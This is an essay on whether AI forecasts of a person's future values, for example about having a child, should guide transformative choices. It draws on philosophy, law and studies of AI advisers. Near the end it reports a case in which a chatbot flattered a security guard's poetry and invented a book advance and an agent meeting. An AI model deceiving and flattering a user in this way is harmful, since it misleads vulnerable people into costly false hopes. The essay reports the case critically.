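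The advice didn't make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Those who had discussed personal problems felt slightly worse straight afterwards, and after two to three weeks the groups didn't differ. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true of the control group, so those who followed it may have been readier to make changes. Other studies look more favourable because they measured different outcomes. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot improved people's mood at the time. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI advice above the most popular advice on the forum Reddit, but they judged the text, not its effects on anyone who followed it.

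Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI-generated future selves on bigger decisions. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each torn between two options, most often about education, work or where to live. Some met an avatar of themselves 30 years older, with an aged face and a copy of their own voice, who had taken one of the options. Others met one avatar for each option. A third group also met an avatar who had taken an option the AI had added, so someone choosing between medicine and engineering might meet a future self who had become a professor of bioengineering. The control group thought the decision over without an avatar.

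| Group | What the researchers counted | Result | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One avatar, for the first option | Switched to that option | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Two avatars | Switched between the two options | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Three avatars | Chose the AI's added option, or in the control group any other option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The first difference could be due to chance. The last is 8 of 40 people compared with 1 of 37, and it probably overstates the avatar's effect, because nobody had suggested a third option to the control group. A written suggestion might have persuaded some of the same people, but no group received one. The researchers asked about choices straight after the conversation, and people who had changed their minds were less committed to their new choice.

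Still, after a conversation of about ten minutes, a fifth of the group preferred a life they had not listed as an option beforehand. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend showing avatars for all the options by default. This would stop a system from favouring one option, but the group that saw two avatars changed their minds more often than any other group.

### Getting the missing reports

One remedy is to give some of the advice at random. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same loop in AI systems that block actions they rate poorly, and proposes checking a random sample of the blocked actions at a known rate. Because the rate is known, a program can weight each result to represent the unchecked actions, as with parents' ratings. In the hypothetical loop, recommending a child to a random 5 percent of the nurses would produce 50 reports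 a year and soon reveal the error.

No adviser should tell a woman to have a child on the basis of a lottery. Near the threshold, however, a program has no good grounds for recommending either choice. With 40 mothers and the spread of responses assumed earlier, the margin of error around the nurses' −0.2 runs from about −0.8 to +0.4. The program could tell the user this and, with her consent, randomize something milder, such as whether she reads mothers' or childless women's accounts first. The comparison would then work like Levitt's coin toss.

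It would also be just as imprecise. If 2,000 women took part and the order swayed 16 in 100 of them, which is the difference between the two groups in the British trial, the estimated effect of having a child would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. That is larger than the average effects in the studies of parenthood. Reducing the margin to 0.3 points would take about 27,000 women. Varying advice only near the threshold also leaves out any group whose estimate is far too low, and the program's mistakes about those groups do the most harm.

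Following up people who decided against the experience is easier to justify. It would give the program ratings of childless life, correct its errors about it, and identify women who later changed their minds and had a child. It would not show how motherhood would have suited the others. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they have received guidance. The British trial kept about 95 percent of its participants over two to three weeks, but Levitt received six-month surveys for little more than a third of his coin tosses, and a study of parenthood would have to last years.

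Reporting uncertainty is the least demanding option. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest giving a range for outcomes that nobody has observed and training the program to do as well as possible in the worst case within that range. The range can start as wide as 0 to 100 percent and narrow with evidence from earlier cases, assuming that outcomes don't shift too much when the program changes. In their simulated lending experiments, this performed nearly as well as a program that had data on every outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise reports only a range when decision-makers may know things missing from the data.

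Ana knows more about herself than any program has recorded, so she should expect a range. She could also ask how many women the program has advised against having a child, and how many of them later became mothers and reported on the experience. If none did, the program has no data on motherhood from the women it discouraged.

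## Whether it is fair to predict a person's values from a group

Suppose a program predicts that Ana would probably lose a little life satisfaction if she had a child, because unmarried nurses in their mid-thirties tend to. Ana objects that the program doesn't know her. She may mean that the forecast is unreliable, which researchers could check, or that even a reliable forecast would be unfair because it treats her as just another unmarried nurse. Philosophers and lawyers have defended versions of the second complaint, mostly in cases involving courts, employers and unconscious patients. To test it, assume the program is accurate, so that among women to whom it gives a 54 percent chance of losing satisfaction, 54 percent do lose it.

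### Evidence about a group and nothing else

Lawyers speak of naked statistical evidence when the evidence shows only how common something is in a group. In the usual example, a blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99 percent of the blue buses in her city, and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) adds a somewhat reliable eyewitness who says the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. If such a witness is right 80 percent of the time, the chance that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company is still (99 × 0.2)/(99 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8), or 96 percent. A civil court has to find only that a claim is more likely than not. Yet even if the Blue Bus Company ran 999 of every 1,000 blue buses, most American courts would not hold it liable, and legal scholars generally agree with them.

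Sharadin offers a medical parallel in which you have signed a directive refusing palliative care in certain circumstances, and you are now unconscious in those circumstances. Your doctors learn that 99.94 percent of people with your demographic characteristics want such care, conclude that you were mistaken about your preference, and treat you. Nobody proposes using a patient preference predictor to override a directive, but it is surprisingly hard to say what your complaint would be. People do misjudge their own preferences, so if the percentage is high enough, the doctors' prediction is more likely than your directive to match what you want.

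One answer is that the doctors have violated your autonomy. People form their preferences for reasons and can revise them. But no one's reason for refusing palliative care is that they are unmarried or 34. Doctors who act on such facts treat your preference as if your demographic group had determined it, so they disregard your capacity to form your own preferences.

Sharadin doubts that acting on a correlation implies that the person's preference isn't autonomous. He imagines a dinner guest who brings wine instead of ale because the host listens to National Public Radio, whose listeners tend to prefer wine. The guest has to think that listening to NPR and preferring wine are somehow connected, but he can still regard the host's taste as her own. If every outside influence made a preference less than autonomous, hardly any preference would be autonomous. The host may take offence if the guest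 says only "I know you listen to NPR", since that suggests NPR accounts for her taste. He can correct this by adding that he wanted to bring something she would like. Sharadin doesn't settle on either view, but he thinks the defenders of the autonomy objection have more left to prove.

The doctors overrule a stated choice and the guest doesn't, which matters more than any difference in their statistics. If the host had asked for ale, bringing wine would have been rude however strong the correlation. Your directive is evidence of what you want, but it is also a decision you were entitled to make. McFarland (2025) reports a similar view from the ethicist Annoni, that autonomy is more than getting what one prefers. McFarland himself denies that AI predictors and autonomy are fundamentally incompatible. On this reading, it is wrong to overrule someone, and a program that informs Ana and leaves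 the decision to her doesn't do that.

Sharadin also thinks that whichever view is right about courts should be right about hospitals, but the two cases seem too different for that. A verdict takes money from a company that disputes the claim, whereas a prediction used to choose a patient's treatment is meant to benefit her. A court could therefore reasonably demand a kind of evidence that Ana doesn't need.

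### What treating someone as an individual requires

People who object to statistics often say that they want others to treat them as individuals. Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, under which you treat someone as an individual if and only if all the relevant information reasonably available to you, statistical or not, informs how you treat her. By this definition, an adviser who has the figures for nurses and knows that Ana turned down a promotion to spend more time with her nephew fails to treat her as an individual if he ignores either.

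Benjamin Eidelson, a legal scholar, objects that this reduces a particular way of wronging a person to a breach of a general duty to be careful with evidence. A meteorologist who ignores her barometer breaches that duty too, but she disrespects nobody. Eidelson argues in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* that people are individuals in the morally important sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they shape their lives and characters through their own choices. Respecting them therefore requires giving reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of the choices by which they have defined themselves, and making predictions that leave room for them to choose differently in future. He compares ignoring someone's choices to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the materials. An employer ignores an applicant's choices, for example, by rejecting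 him for a criminal record despite obvious evidence that he has reformed.

Neither condition forbids group evidence, and Eidelson argues that leaving it out can make an adviser misjudge the individual. Professors respond more readily to white men's requests for mentoring. Suppose they accept 60 percent of white men's requests and 40 percent of other students'. A white man with six mentors and a black woman with four would then have shown the same initiative, since each asked ten professors. An admissions committee that ignored race and sex would rank him above her. Ana's messages need a similar correction. Nurses who have seen births go wrong may write about birth more anxiously than other women who want a child just as much. A program that had her messages but not her occupation could mistake professional knowledge for reluctance.

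Personal evidence is also hard to separate from group evidence. Liu and Liang (2020) discuss a man named Austin, against whom the evidence is supposedly purely statistical. They point out that this evidence includes his age, his race and where he was standing, which are all facts about him. Ana's occupation is also a fact about her, and unlike her age, she chose it. By Eidelson's standard, an adviser asking what kind of person she is should give her occupation more weight than her age, even if age predicts her satisfaction better.

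Munch and Knudsen think Eidelson's account is too broad, because locking someone up violates his autonomy without necessarily disregarding his individuality. They propose that treating people as individuals means noticing that they act on their own beliefs, desires and intentions. Sometimes people also act together, as members of a group that has intentions of its own, and then an observer can go wrong by considering only the individual. Ana and her partner are deciding together, so a forecast that used her traits but left out what they intend to do about work and childcare would miss an important part of their choice.

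Ana can therefore fairly complain that she isn't being treated as an individual if a program uses three demographic facts about her when it could have asked about her choices. The program's designers can answer this complaint by having it ask her. Once she has told the program everything relevant, she can't make the same complaint because it uses other women's reports to interpret what she said.

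### Whether a belief can wrong someone

The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that a belief can wrong a person even if the believer never acts on it. In their example, a recovering alcoholic stays sober at a reception, but someone spills a drink on his sleeve. His wife smells it when he gets home, and he can see that she thinks he has relapsed. Her evidence is good, yet he is hurt and seems entitled to an apology. They reason that people have a reasonable interest in what others believe about them, and that an unfair belief damages that interest even when the evidence supports it. Basu is most concerned with beliefs inferred from someone's race or sex.

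Critics usually say the wrong lies in something other than the belief. The wife could have asked before making up her mind, and she accused him with her expression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on discrimination describes a manager who decides to fire someone and then forgets to hand over the notice. People might call his thought discriminatory, but he has also made a decision, so the case doesn't show that a belief alone can wrong anyone. Critics add that a duty not to believe what the evidence supports would make people's beliefs about each other less accurate. This can harm the person the duty is meant to protect, as when a nurse misses an illness because she refuses to consider that the patient's background makes it more likely.

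For Ana the difference between a probability and a conclusion matters more. It is hard to see what she could resent if her sister reads the figures and thinks there is a 54 percent chance that Ana would be less satisfied as a mother, since that makes it almost as likely that she would be more satisfied. Ana could resent her sister for concluding that she isn't cut out for motherhood, which the statistics don't support anyway. The example of the alcoholic is also persuasive in large part because the people in it are married. A program has no such relationship with Ana, so Basu and Schroeder's objection applies mainly to friends, relatives and doctors who turn the program's number into a settled opinion of her.

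### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that a decision-maker who might seriously harm someone shouldn't presume that a rule fits that person, however accurate it is on average. A rule fitted to averages is wrong for some people. Nobody can identify them in advance, since anyone who could would correct the rule, and they have done nothing to deserve the error. The decision-maker should therefore consider how much information about the person the rule uses, how uncertain its result is, and how bad the harm would be.

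The model for this right comes from criminal law. In 1976 the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences, ruling that a judgment so serious and irrevocable requires considering the character and record of the individual offender. A decision can be correct and still violate the right. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would wrong even the defendants who happened to get the correct sentence. A careful decision can also be mistaken without violating anyone's right.

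If acting wrongly is L times as bad as wrongly failing to act, acting is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). For a bottle of wine, L is about 1, so the threshold is about 50 percent. If L is 9, the threshold is 90 percent, and if L is 99, it is 99 percent. Collecting more data about the person may not be enough to reach a high threshold, because some uncertainty is about things that haven't happened yet. Cen and Raghavan's extreme case is a proposal to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. No information available at birth could make anyone certain enough to justify this.

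Human advisers generalise too. Ana's colleague draws on the handful of nurses she has known, which is less data than a program has, and she gives no margin of error. Cen and Raghavan accept this, but they point out that a widely used program repeats its mistakes. If five employers each wrongly reject 30 percent of good applicants, independently of one another, only about 2 good applicants in 1,000 are rejected by all five (0.3⁵). If all five instead use the same program, which wrongly rejects just 10 percent, then 100 in 1,000 are rejected everywhere, even though each employer makes a third as many mistakes. Similarly, Ana's sister, colleague and doctor will probably be wrong about her in different ways, while a million women who consult one chatbot may all hear the same error.

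Letting people appeal to a human is an obvious remedy, but according to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This is a reason not to let officials overrule a program on a hunch. It isn't a reason to stop requiring more certainty for more harmful decisions, because designers can build that requirement into the program.

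### Villiger's dilemma

The objections so far apply to any prediction about a person, including whether she will repay a loan. Villiger has one that applies specifically to transformative choices. It builds on his point that a program needs a generalisation before it can predict anything from personal data. The generalisation can come from two places:

- If it comes from people who have lived the outcome, the values concern the outcome, but they are the reference class's values and not her own.
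- If it comes from her own past, the values are her own, but they concern other things, because she has never lived anything equivalent.

So her own values about the outcome stay hidden, whichever way the program works. Villiger also asks what she should do if the two sources conflict.

Villiger contrasts having a child with choosing ice cream. If someone has always chosen vanilla over strawberry, a program can predict her next choice from her own record. She has no such record for having a first child, so Villiger considers whether a subtler pattern might replace it. Suppose that she wrote enthusiastically before training as a nurse, moving city and getting a dog, and that the more enthusiastic she was, the more she valued the result. A program could apply the same rule to what she has written about having a child. Villiger rejects this because, if she can't know in advance what motherhood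 is worth to her, he sees no reason why her enthusiasm should predict it. The rule also wouldn't show why she would value it.

Researchers can, however, test whether enthusiasm predicts value by studying people who have since become parents. Tran and colleagues' German results suggest that Villiger is right to doubt that it does. But his conclusion then depends on data about other parents, not on the structure of the dilemma. The same kind of data would show how much weight to give each source when they disagree.

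The dilemma therefore doesn't show that predictions about Ana must be inaccurate. Villiger grants as much when he supposes that the predicted values are correct and asks what would still be missing. Part of his answer is what Paul calls epistemic alienation, which means that the values guiding Ana's decision are not her own. (Paul also thinks she would be alienated from the mother she might become, which is a separate problem about her future self.)

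Calling the predicted values the reference class's values blurs the distinction between where the evidence comes from and whose values it is about. When a doctor tells Ana that a drug makes a third of patients nauseous, the evidence comes from other patients, but any nausea she went on to have would be hers. In the same way, other mothers' ratings can be evidence of how much she would value motherhood by her own later standards. Predicting from her own past also requires generalising. Even the prediction that she will like vanilla ice cream because she has liked it before assumes that tastes in ice cream tend to last, which people know partly from watching each other.

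Villiger is right that a bare number gives Ana no reason she can examine. If she has a child because a program predicted 7.8, or stays childless because it predicted 7.2, she is acting on a result without knowing what it is based on. She can partly overcome this by asking what mothers like her gained and lost. Some may mention being needed, and others losing evenings with friends. She can then ask herself how much she cares about each. Deferring to the prediction risks alienation, but the risk is smaller if she uses the prediction to find out what to think about.

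The answer for a P4, the language model trained on a patient's own writing, depends on its purpose. In substituted judgement, the aim is to make the choice the patient would have made, and she would have made it without having lived the outcome. Her own earlier values are therefore the right ones to use, even though they concern other things. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* presents the P4 as better than demographic prediction by the standard that a prediction should use only information the patient would accept as related to her preferences. But the model interprets her emails through patterns in other people's writing, so this advantage is a matter of degree. If doctors used a P4 to estimate how a patient would value life after an operation that leaves her paralysed, the whole dilemma would return.

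### Four uses of the same prediction

If Ana asks for a forecast, most of the objections are weak, because nobody overrules her and she can reject the result or correct the facts behind it. Refusing to tell her about women in similar circumstances would leave her with fewer and less reliable reports. Her adviser still has to ask about her own choices and plans, and should tell her the 54 percent figure rather than what she "would" feel.

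The same forecast is more objectionable if a health app sends it to her unprompted because she has turned 34. She hasn't told the app what she cares about, and the message suggests, as the wine did to the host, that her age and occupation settle what she wants. An explanation might remove that suggestion, but few notifications include one. Advisers sometimes have a duty to speak first, and a doctor should tell Ana that a drug she takes could harm a pregnancy. A forecast of what she would come to value is less urgent, so the app could ask whether she wants it.

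When a patient is unconscious, somebody else has to decide for her. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* notes that even a personalised prediction is an inference, and so differs in kind from a preference that a patient has formed, considered and authorised. This is a decisive reason not to use a prediction against a clear directive, but a weaker reason to prefer a relative's guess, which is also an inference. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, also compares a program's predictions with relatives' guesses. Neither a program nor a relative can restore a patient's autonomy if that means making her own decisions. If autonomy means receiving treatment that fits her preferences, a program may help, though less so if she is unusual for her age or sex or her community is poorly represented in the data.

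Some patients have nobody who can speak for them, and then a prediction may be the only evidence of what they wanted. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, warns that designers must still decide which facts to include and how to weigh them, and that several reasonable models may result. Earp and colleagues observe that doctors can't count on checking a prediction later, since a patient who recovers may answer differently from how she would have answered before, perhaps because the illness changed her. They also describe a proposal that avoids much of this difficulty, in which a P4 would draft an advance directive while the person can still decide, and she would correct and approve it, making the prediction her own decision before anyone had to use it.

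A more troubling proposal is to use a P4 on patients who can still decide. Villiger cites Schwan, who thinks it might help justify overruling a patient whose choice conflicts with her deeper commitments. This is close to a palliative care case that Sharadin invented as an example of something nobody would advocate, though here the evidence is more personal. Better evidence could justify asking the patient whether she has considered the conflict, but it doesn't give doctors her authority over her own life.

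Objections of every kind are strongest when an institution uses the prediction to decide who gets something. Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, describes employers who hesitate to promote women because more women than men of a certain age leave their careers for family reasons. Suppose that 20 percent of the women in a firm would leave within five years and 10 percent of the men. An employer who promotes only men avoids some departures, but he also denies promotion to the 80 percent of women who would have stayed. They lose promotions for his benefit, although he could have considered what each woman had done and said about her plans. GeoMatch raises a different problem. To produce more jobs overall, it could send Amal to the town where she is less likely to find work. She could object that the program doesn't put her interests first, and even a perfect forecast wouldn't answer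 that objection.

A fertility clinic might similarly refuse unmarried nurses because 54 percent of them would lose satisfaction as mothers. By the rule above, this could be worthwhile only if wrongly refusing a woman were less than 1.2 times (54/46) as bad as wrongly treating one. Wrongly refusing her is surely worse than that, since a woman who asks for treatment has accepted the risk of disappointment but has not agreed to be refused. If the clinic has too few places, it could choose by the chance that treatment will succeed, which doesn't require judging what any of the women will value, or it could draw lots.

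## Whether a predicted future self should guide the choice

Ana could have an accurate forecast from an adviser who treats her fairly and still not know what to do with it. The forecast gives her a reason to act only if the authority premise of the imputation argument is true, that is, if what she would come to value is a reason for her now. People often reason as if it is true. Harman describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should.

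A mother of four could reason the same way about having a fifth child. In Harman's example, she has a happy family and a fulfilling career but can barely make ends meet, and she knows that another child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. She also knows that once the child existed, she would find the thought of life without it unbearable. She shouldn't have the child, even though she would be glad she did.

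### Why later gladness can mislead

Harman identifies a principle that seems to support both arguments. If you can reasonably expect to prefer something later, and you will be no worse at judging it then, you should prefer it now. A parallel principle about beliefs is plausible. If Ana knows that tomorrow, with better evidence, she will believe that a bridge is closed, she should believe it today. But the goal of belief is always truth, which is the same on both days. What it is reasonable to prefer can change, because it depends partly on whom a person loves. The fifth child's mother has a reason to prefer a world with that child in it only once the child exists.

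A person also should not simply choose the option she would be more strongly glad about. The mother would be only mildly glad to have stopped at four, because prudence evokes weaker feelings than love does. If parents write more passionately about their choice than childless people do, a program trained on their writing could similarly overestimate how good the choice was.

In ordinary cases, later gladness is still good evidence of a reason for a choice, though it isn't the reason itself. Harman should have worked because finishing the paper mattered more than seeing the film, which is also why she would be glad to have done so. According to Harman, gladness stops being a good sign when a person can see that it would be unreasonable, or that it would come from misleading evidence, from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with who she would otherwise have been. She illustrates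 the last case with someone considering the Army Reserve, who is content to be lazy and likes challenging authority. Training would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value the change, but Harman thinks this doesn't show that she should enlist.

Ana can use this list to weigh her evidence. A forecast that nine in ten women like her would choose motherhood again should influence her very little, because those women love the particular children they have. A forecast of the difference in life satisfaction between mothers and childless women is less affected by that love, because each woman rates her own present life and no mother has to imagine life without her child.

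Harman's argument shows that Ana needn't adopt a mother's preferences now, but it doesn't show that they are irrelevant to her choice. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people who trace all reasons to desires can't explain why future reasons have authority in the present. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was partly right, since future reasons sometimes do have that authority. When Ana pays into a pension, for example, she provides for wants she will have at 70 but doesn't have yet.

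The pension case is easier because Ana will want an income at 70 whatever she decides now, whereas she will have a mother's preferences only if she becomes a mother. A rule that a preference can't count in favour of the choice that produces it seems to exclude too much. Ana will enjoy a holiday only if she goes on it, and her enjoyment is a good reason to go. Harman considers a similar rule and doubts that it explains everything that goes wrong. Motherhood is harder than the holiday because Ana already cares about enjoying herself, but becoming a mother might create the standard by which she would judge motherhood a success.

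### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew developed his way of weighting past, present and future selves after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he compares these selves to the members of a group, with the present self deciding for all of them. The present self should give some weight to future selves, who will live with the result, and perhaps to past selves, whose sacrifices put it where it is. If motherhood meant giving up her job as a nurse, Ana might owe something to her younger self, who worked for years to qualify.

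In the earlier example, Ana rated the prospect of having a child at 6.8 by her present values and at 8.1 by the values she would have as a mother. Suppose she rates a childless life at 7 and would go on doing so if she stayed childless. If w is the weight she gives her present values, then

value of having a child = w × 6.8 + (1 − w) × 8.1.

This is more than 7 whenever w is below about 0.85, so she should have a child unless her present values get at least about 85% of the weight.

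The threshold depends on the forecasts, and small errors in them can matter as much as large disagreements about the weights. If Ana would also grow into a childless life and come to rate it at 7.5, having a child would be better only if w were below 0.75. If the childless life is instead rated at 7, but mothers use the scale one point more generously than childless women, her 8.1 should be adjusted to 7.1 and the threshold falls to one third.

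Even with perfect forecasts, Ana would have to choose w. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance because it rationally requires only that the weights add up to one. Pettigrew does give reasons to prefer some weights. In one of his examples, Fernando can irrevocably pledge a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that in retirement he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando may give more weight to selves who resemble his present self, which favours the pledge.

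Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should buy the portraits, although many people would think her later values are better. Pettigrew's theory can also accommodate that judgement, because it lets people give morally better values more weight. Burri doubts that any decision theory could offer much more than such pointers.

Suppose Ana gives more weight to future selves that are similar to her present self. The more motherhood would change her, the less weight she would give to her values as a mother. This is awkward because a forecast of those values would then count least when she couldn't have guessed them from her present ones.

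### Making a self instead of predicting one

Ana would partly make her later values herself, by choosing and by what she did afterwards, whereas Pettigrew's sum treats them as facts for her to find out and weigh. Several philosophers think that relying on a forecast can interfere with self-authorship, which means making one's own life and values through one's choices and commitments.

Paul is concerned about alienation. In *Uncomfortable Decisions*, she and the psychologist Paul Bloom describe someone choosing between two careers. Life as a dentist would score +4 for happiness and life as a pianist +2, although the pianist would call her life much more satisfying. Either way she would be glad of her choice, because her career would have shaped the tastes by which she judged it. Paul says that if the dentist's life didn't grow out of anything she cares about now, it would replace her present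 preferences instead of extending them. If she chose it for the +4 alone, she would be alienated from the decision, because she hadn't judged the two lives herself, and from the dentist she became, whose values would be foreign to her.

A later self's approval can also come from rationalising. Sebo and Paul, in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, describe someone who considers a career in finance so that she can give most of her salary to charity. After some years among bankers, she might conclude that she needs to spend more on herself to stay productive. She might have learned this about work, or it might be an excuse for behaviour she picked up from her colleagues. A forecast that she would be content doesn't distinguish between the two.

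However, Paul's standard requires a person to imagine each life accurately before choosing, and she thinks nobody can do this for a first child. Ana would fall short of it whether or not she consulted a forecast. Harman adds that many people who can't picture parenthood and don't yet long for it have children because others tell them they will find it worthwhile, and that many of them end up loving it. This is only her impression, but it suggests that relying on what others say needn't leave a parent estranged from her life.

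Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. *Transformative Choices* (Chang, 2015) explains this as a change of question. Instead of asking what motherhood would be like, Ana asks whether she wants to find out. She can value finding out without knowing what she would learn. But growing old without children would also teach her things she can't know now, so she would still have to decide which discovery she wanted more. And if the forecast were that she would probably be miserable, curiosity would be a poor reason to go ahead.

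The philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes predicting what one will want from deciding what to want. A person predicts by estimating, as an observer would, what she is likely to want or do, and decides by considering what is worth wanting and making up her mind. A gambler who has resolved to quit, and then checks his record to see whether he will, has stopped deciding what to do and started predicting it. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) quotes Matthieu Queloz's similar complaint that personalised AI advisers seek "to predict what the agent must decide".

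This is a good objection to a program that predicts whether Ana will have a child and offers the prediction as advice. It has less force against a forecast of how motherhood would affect her, because she can't decide how she will feel after a year of broken sleep, even if she decides to put her family first. Predicting one's own behavior can also help in carrying out a decision, as when the gambler's record gives him a good reason to stay away from casinos.

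Chang emphasizes commitment. She argues that a choice can itself transform a person, before any of its consequences do. In her example, a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up a life of luxury to work as a volunteer doctor in a war zone. By committing herself, the surgeon creates a new reason. No forecast could have revealed this reason, since it didn't exist until she chose.

Critics reply that if choosing could create reasons, anyone could justify anything. The philosopher Jerry Cohen's example is a gangster who would gain a reason to shoot his enemy in the knees just by choosing to. Chang answers that the power to create reasons has limits. As Lang describes her view, it applies to hard choices, where neither option is better than the other and the difficulty isn't a lack of information. A forecast that Ana has a 54 percent chance of losing satisfaction doesn't make her choice hard in this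 sense, because it reflects uncertainty about the outcome. She should first collect what evidence she can. If the choice remained hard, commitment could settle it, but it couldn't tell her which life to commit to.

Agnes Callard, another philosopher, uses the word "aspiration" for working towards a value that one only partly grasps. A student may go to concerts because she wants to come to love music, although most of them still bore her. A teacher can guide her, but she has to learn to love it herself. According to Lang, Callard thinks the student understands part of her reasons now and will fully understand the rest only once she has become the person she hopes to be. Ana could aspire to motherhood in this way by looking after her nephew Leo every weekend, partly to understand what her sister finds in being a mother.

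Callard's account fits choices that take years better than a model that treats them as a single decision. But Lang warns that people's ideas of who they want to be can be vague, contradictory or romanticised, and can change. Ana might be aspiring to a version of motherhood that hardly anyone lives. She could also practise only up to a point, because she would come to understand much of what she hoped to after the birth, when she couldn't give up motherhood as a bored student can give up concerts. Other mothers' reports could correct her picture of motherhood before she committed herself to it.

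### Why people dislike handing over a decision

Bloom and Paul begin with a joke about a behavioural economist who agonises over a job offer. A friend reminds her that she studies decisions for a living and tells her to list the pros and cons, give each a weight and add them up. She yells at him that this is serious.

People willingly use data, as when travellers read hotel ratings or patients ask about survival rates, but they object when something other than their own judgement settles an important question. Bloom and Paul cite several experiments on this but ran none themselves. Keren and Teigen found that people are happy to toss a coin to decide between the opera and the theatre but not to decide which life to save. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people stop using algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when stopping is an error. In some of the tasks that Logg and colleagues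 studied, though, people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a human's.

Bloom and Paul consider two explanations. People may want autonomy, meaning control of the decision, or authenticity, which here means choosing by understanding what each life would be like. Suppose an AI uses the experience of people similar to the economist to predict which job she would like more, then declines the other offer for her. She has neither autonomy nor authenticity. If the AI instead gives her the scores and she chooses, she has autonomy but, by Paul's standard, not authenticity.

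Bloom and Paul both think people want autonomy, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Bloom expects people to be comfortable with the scores as long as they trust the data and make the final choice. He argues that if an AI can predict happiness, it could also predict how meaningful a life would feel, so people's other values are no reason to reject its help. Paul thinks numbers leave out too much of what makes one life different from another.

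Most people in the British trial were willing to follow a chatbot's advice, at least on minor problems, which supports Bloom's view. Bloom and Paul also cite Oktar and Lombrozo's finding that people favour intuition over deliberation when authenticity matters to them. If so, much of the unease may be about calculation in general, including the careful comparison that Paul recommends. In any case, people's unease wouldn't prove that they are right to feel it, since someone might feel just as uneasy about a vaccine that she has excellent reason to take.

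### AI advisers and the appearance of choice

Register and colleagues propose digital life models, which would simulate a person's future. They want these simulations to supply the understanding that Paul finds missing from a score alone. They think the simulations could in principle make a transformative choice more rational and more authentic by showing someone how likely each outcome is and how much she would value it. They acknowledge that the simulations could also improperly shape people's decisions.

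If Paul is right that mothers learn something no description can teach, the simulation they propose won't teach it either, just as a black-and-white film about tomatoes wouldn't show Mary what red looks like. But if the simulation does feel like a glimpse of motherhood, it may persuade Ana far more than its data justify. Avatars of future selves seem able to persuade people in this way.

Lang prefers an adviser that reasons with the user. It would model both who the user is and who they want to be, and give advice meant to narrow the gap. For example, a man who wants to be a vegetarian might ask whether to accept a meat dish from a generous host, then reject the adviser's answer, saying he no longer holds those values. The adviser may have misunderstood him, he may have changed, or he may be making an excuse. An adviser that always accepts his latest statement will indulge his excuses, but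 one that always holds him to his old values won't let him grow. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem, and proposes that the adviser ask what changed, explain its doubts, and demand more justification when a change is large, sudden and poorly explained.

Such an adviser could go wrong just after a birth, when a new mother's values may change suddenly and she may be unable to explain why. Lang accepts that a transformative experience can justify a radical change, but the adviser would have to recognise that she had undergone one. In the Google DeepMind simulation described earlier, assistants that pulled users strongly towards their old values did the most harm after a sudden change. Lang also worries that people trust machines too readily, so a false claim about someone's values could come true because they believed it. He would therefore limit the adviser to text and plain factual statements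 by default.

Before the birth, the design has a different limitation. Lang's adviser would tell Ana what it predicts she would advise herself if she were more like the person she wants to be. It wouldn't tell her what she ought to do. But Ana doesn't know whether she wants to be a mother, so the adviser has no clear gap to narrow between who she is and who she wants to be. Its questions would probably help her more than its advice.

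Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI advisers can give people only the appearance of choosing. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" to mean making a transformative and largely irrevocable choice while fully aware of the life one is giving up. People can also drift into a life through many small steps, or be led into new values without really choosing them. Ji fears that AI makes drifting look like opting. For example, a ranked list of careers can make one future seem sensible before the user has worked out what she wants. A probability can make an open question about her values look like an ordinary forecast.

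One of Ji's cases is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet an agent. The agent never came, and he took more than 500 printed pages of chat to the company's office. The case shows how far a chatbot can shape someone's ambitions, but the chatbot harmed him by inventing a contract, so the case is little evidence about honest forecasts. *The Intercepted Self*, by Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, raises a concern that would apply even to honest systems: assistants increasingly anticipate what people would do and so act before they do.

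Ji doesn't measure how often people mistake drifting for opting. Families and teachers also present some futures as sensible and leave others out, though a program's assumptions may be harder to see than a relative's familiar bias. Ji's remedies are therefore useful even if the diagnosis is too general. Designers should state what a system can't know and which values it assumes, allow for users who couldn't easily recover from a mistake, and help people return to options they gave up because of bad advice. A false prediction about motherhood would be hard to repair in this way, because a woman can't undo having a child or regain lost fertile years.

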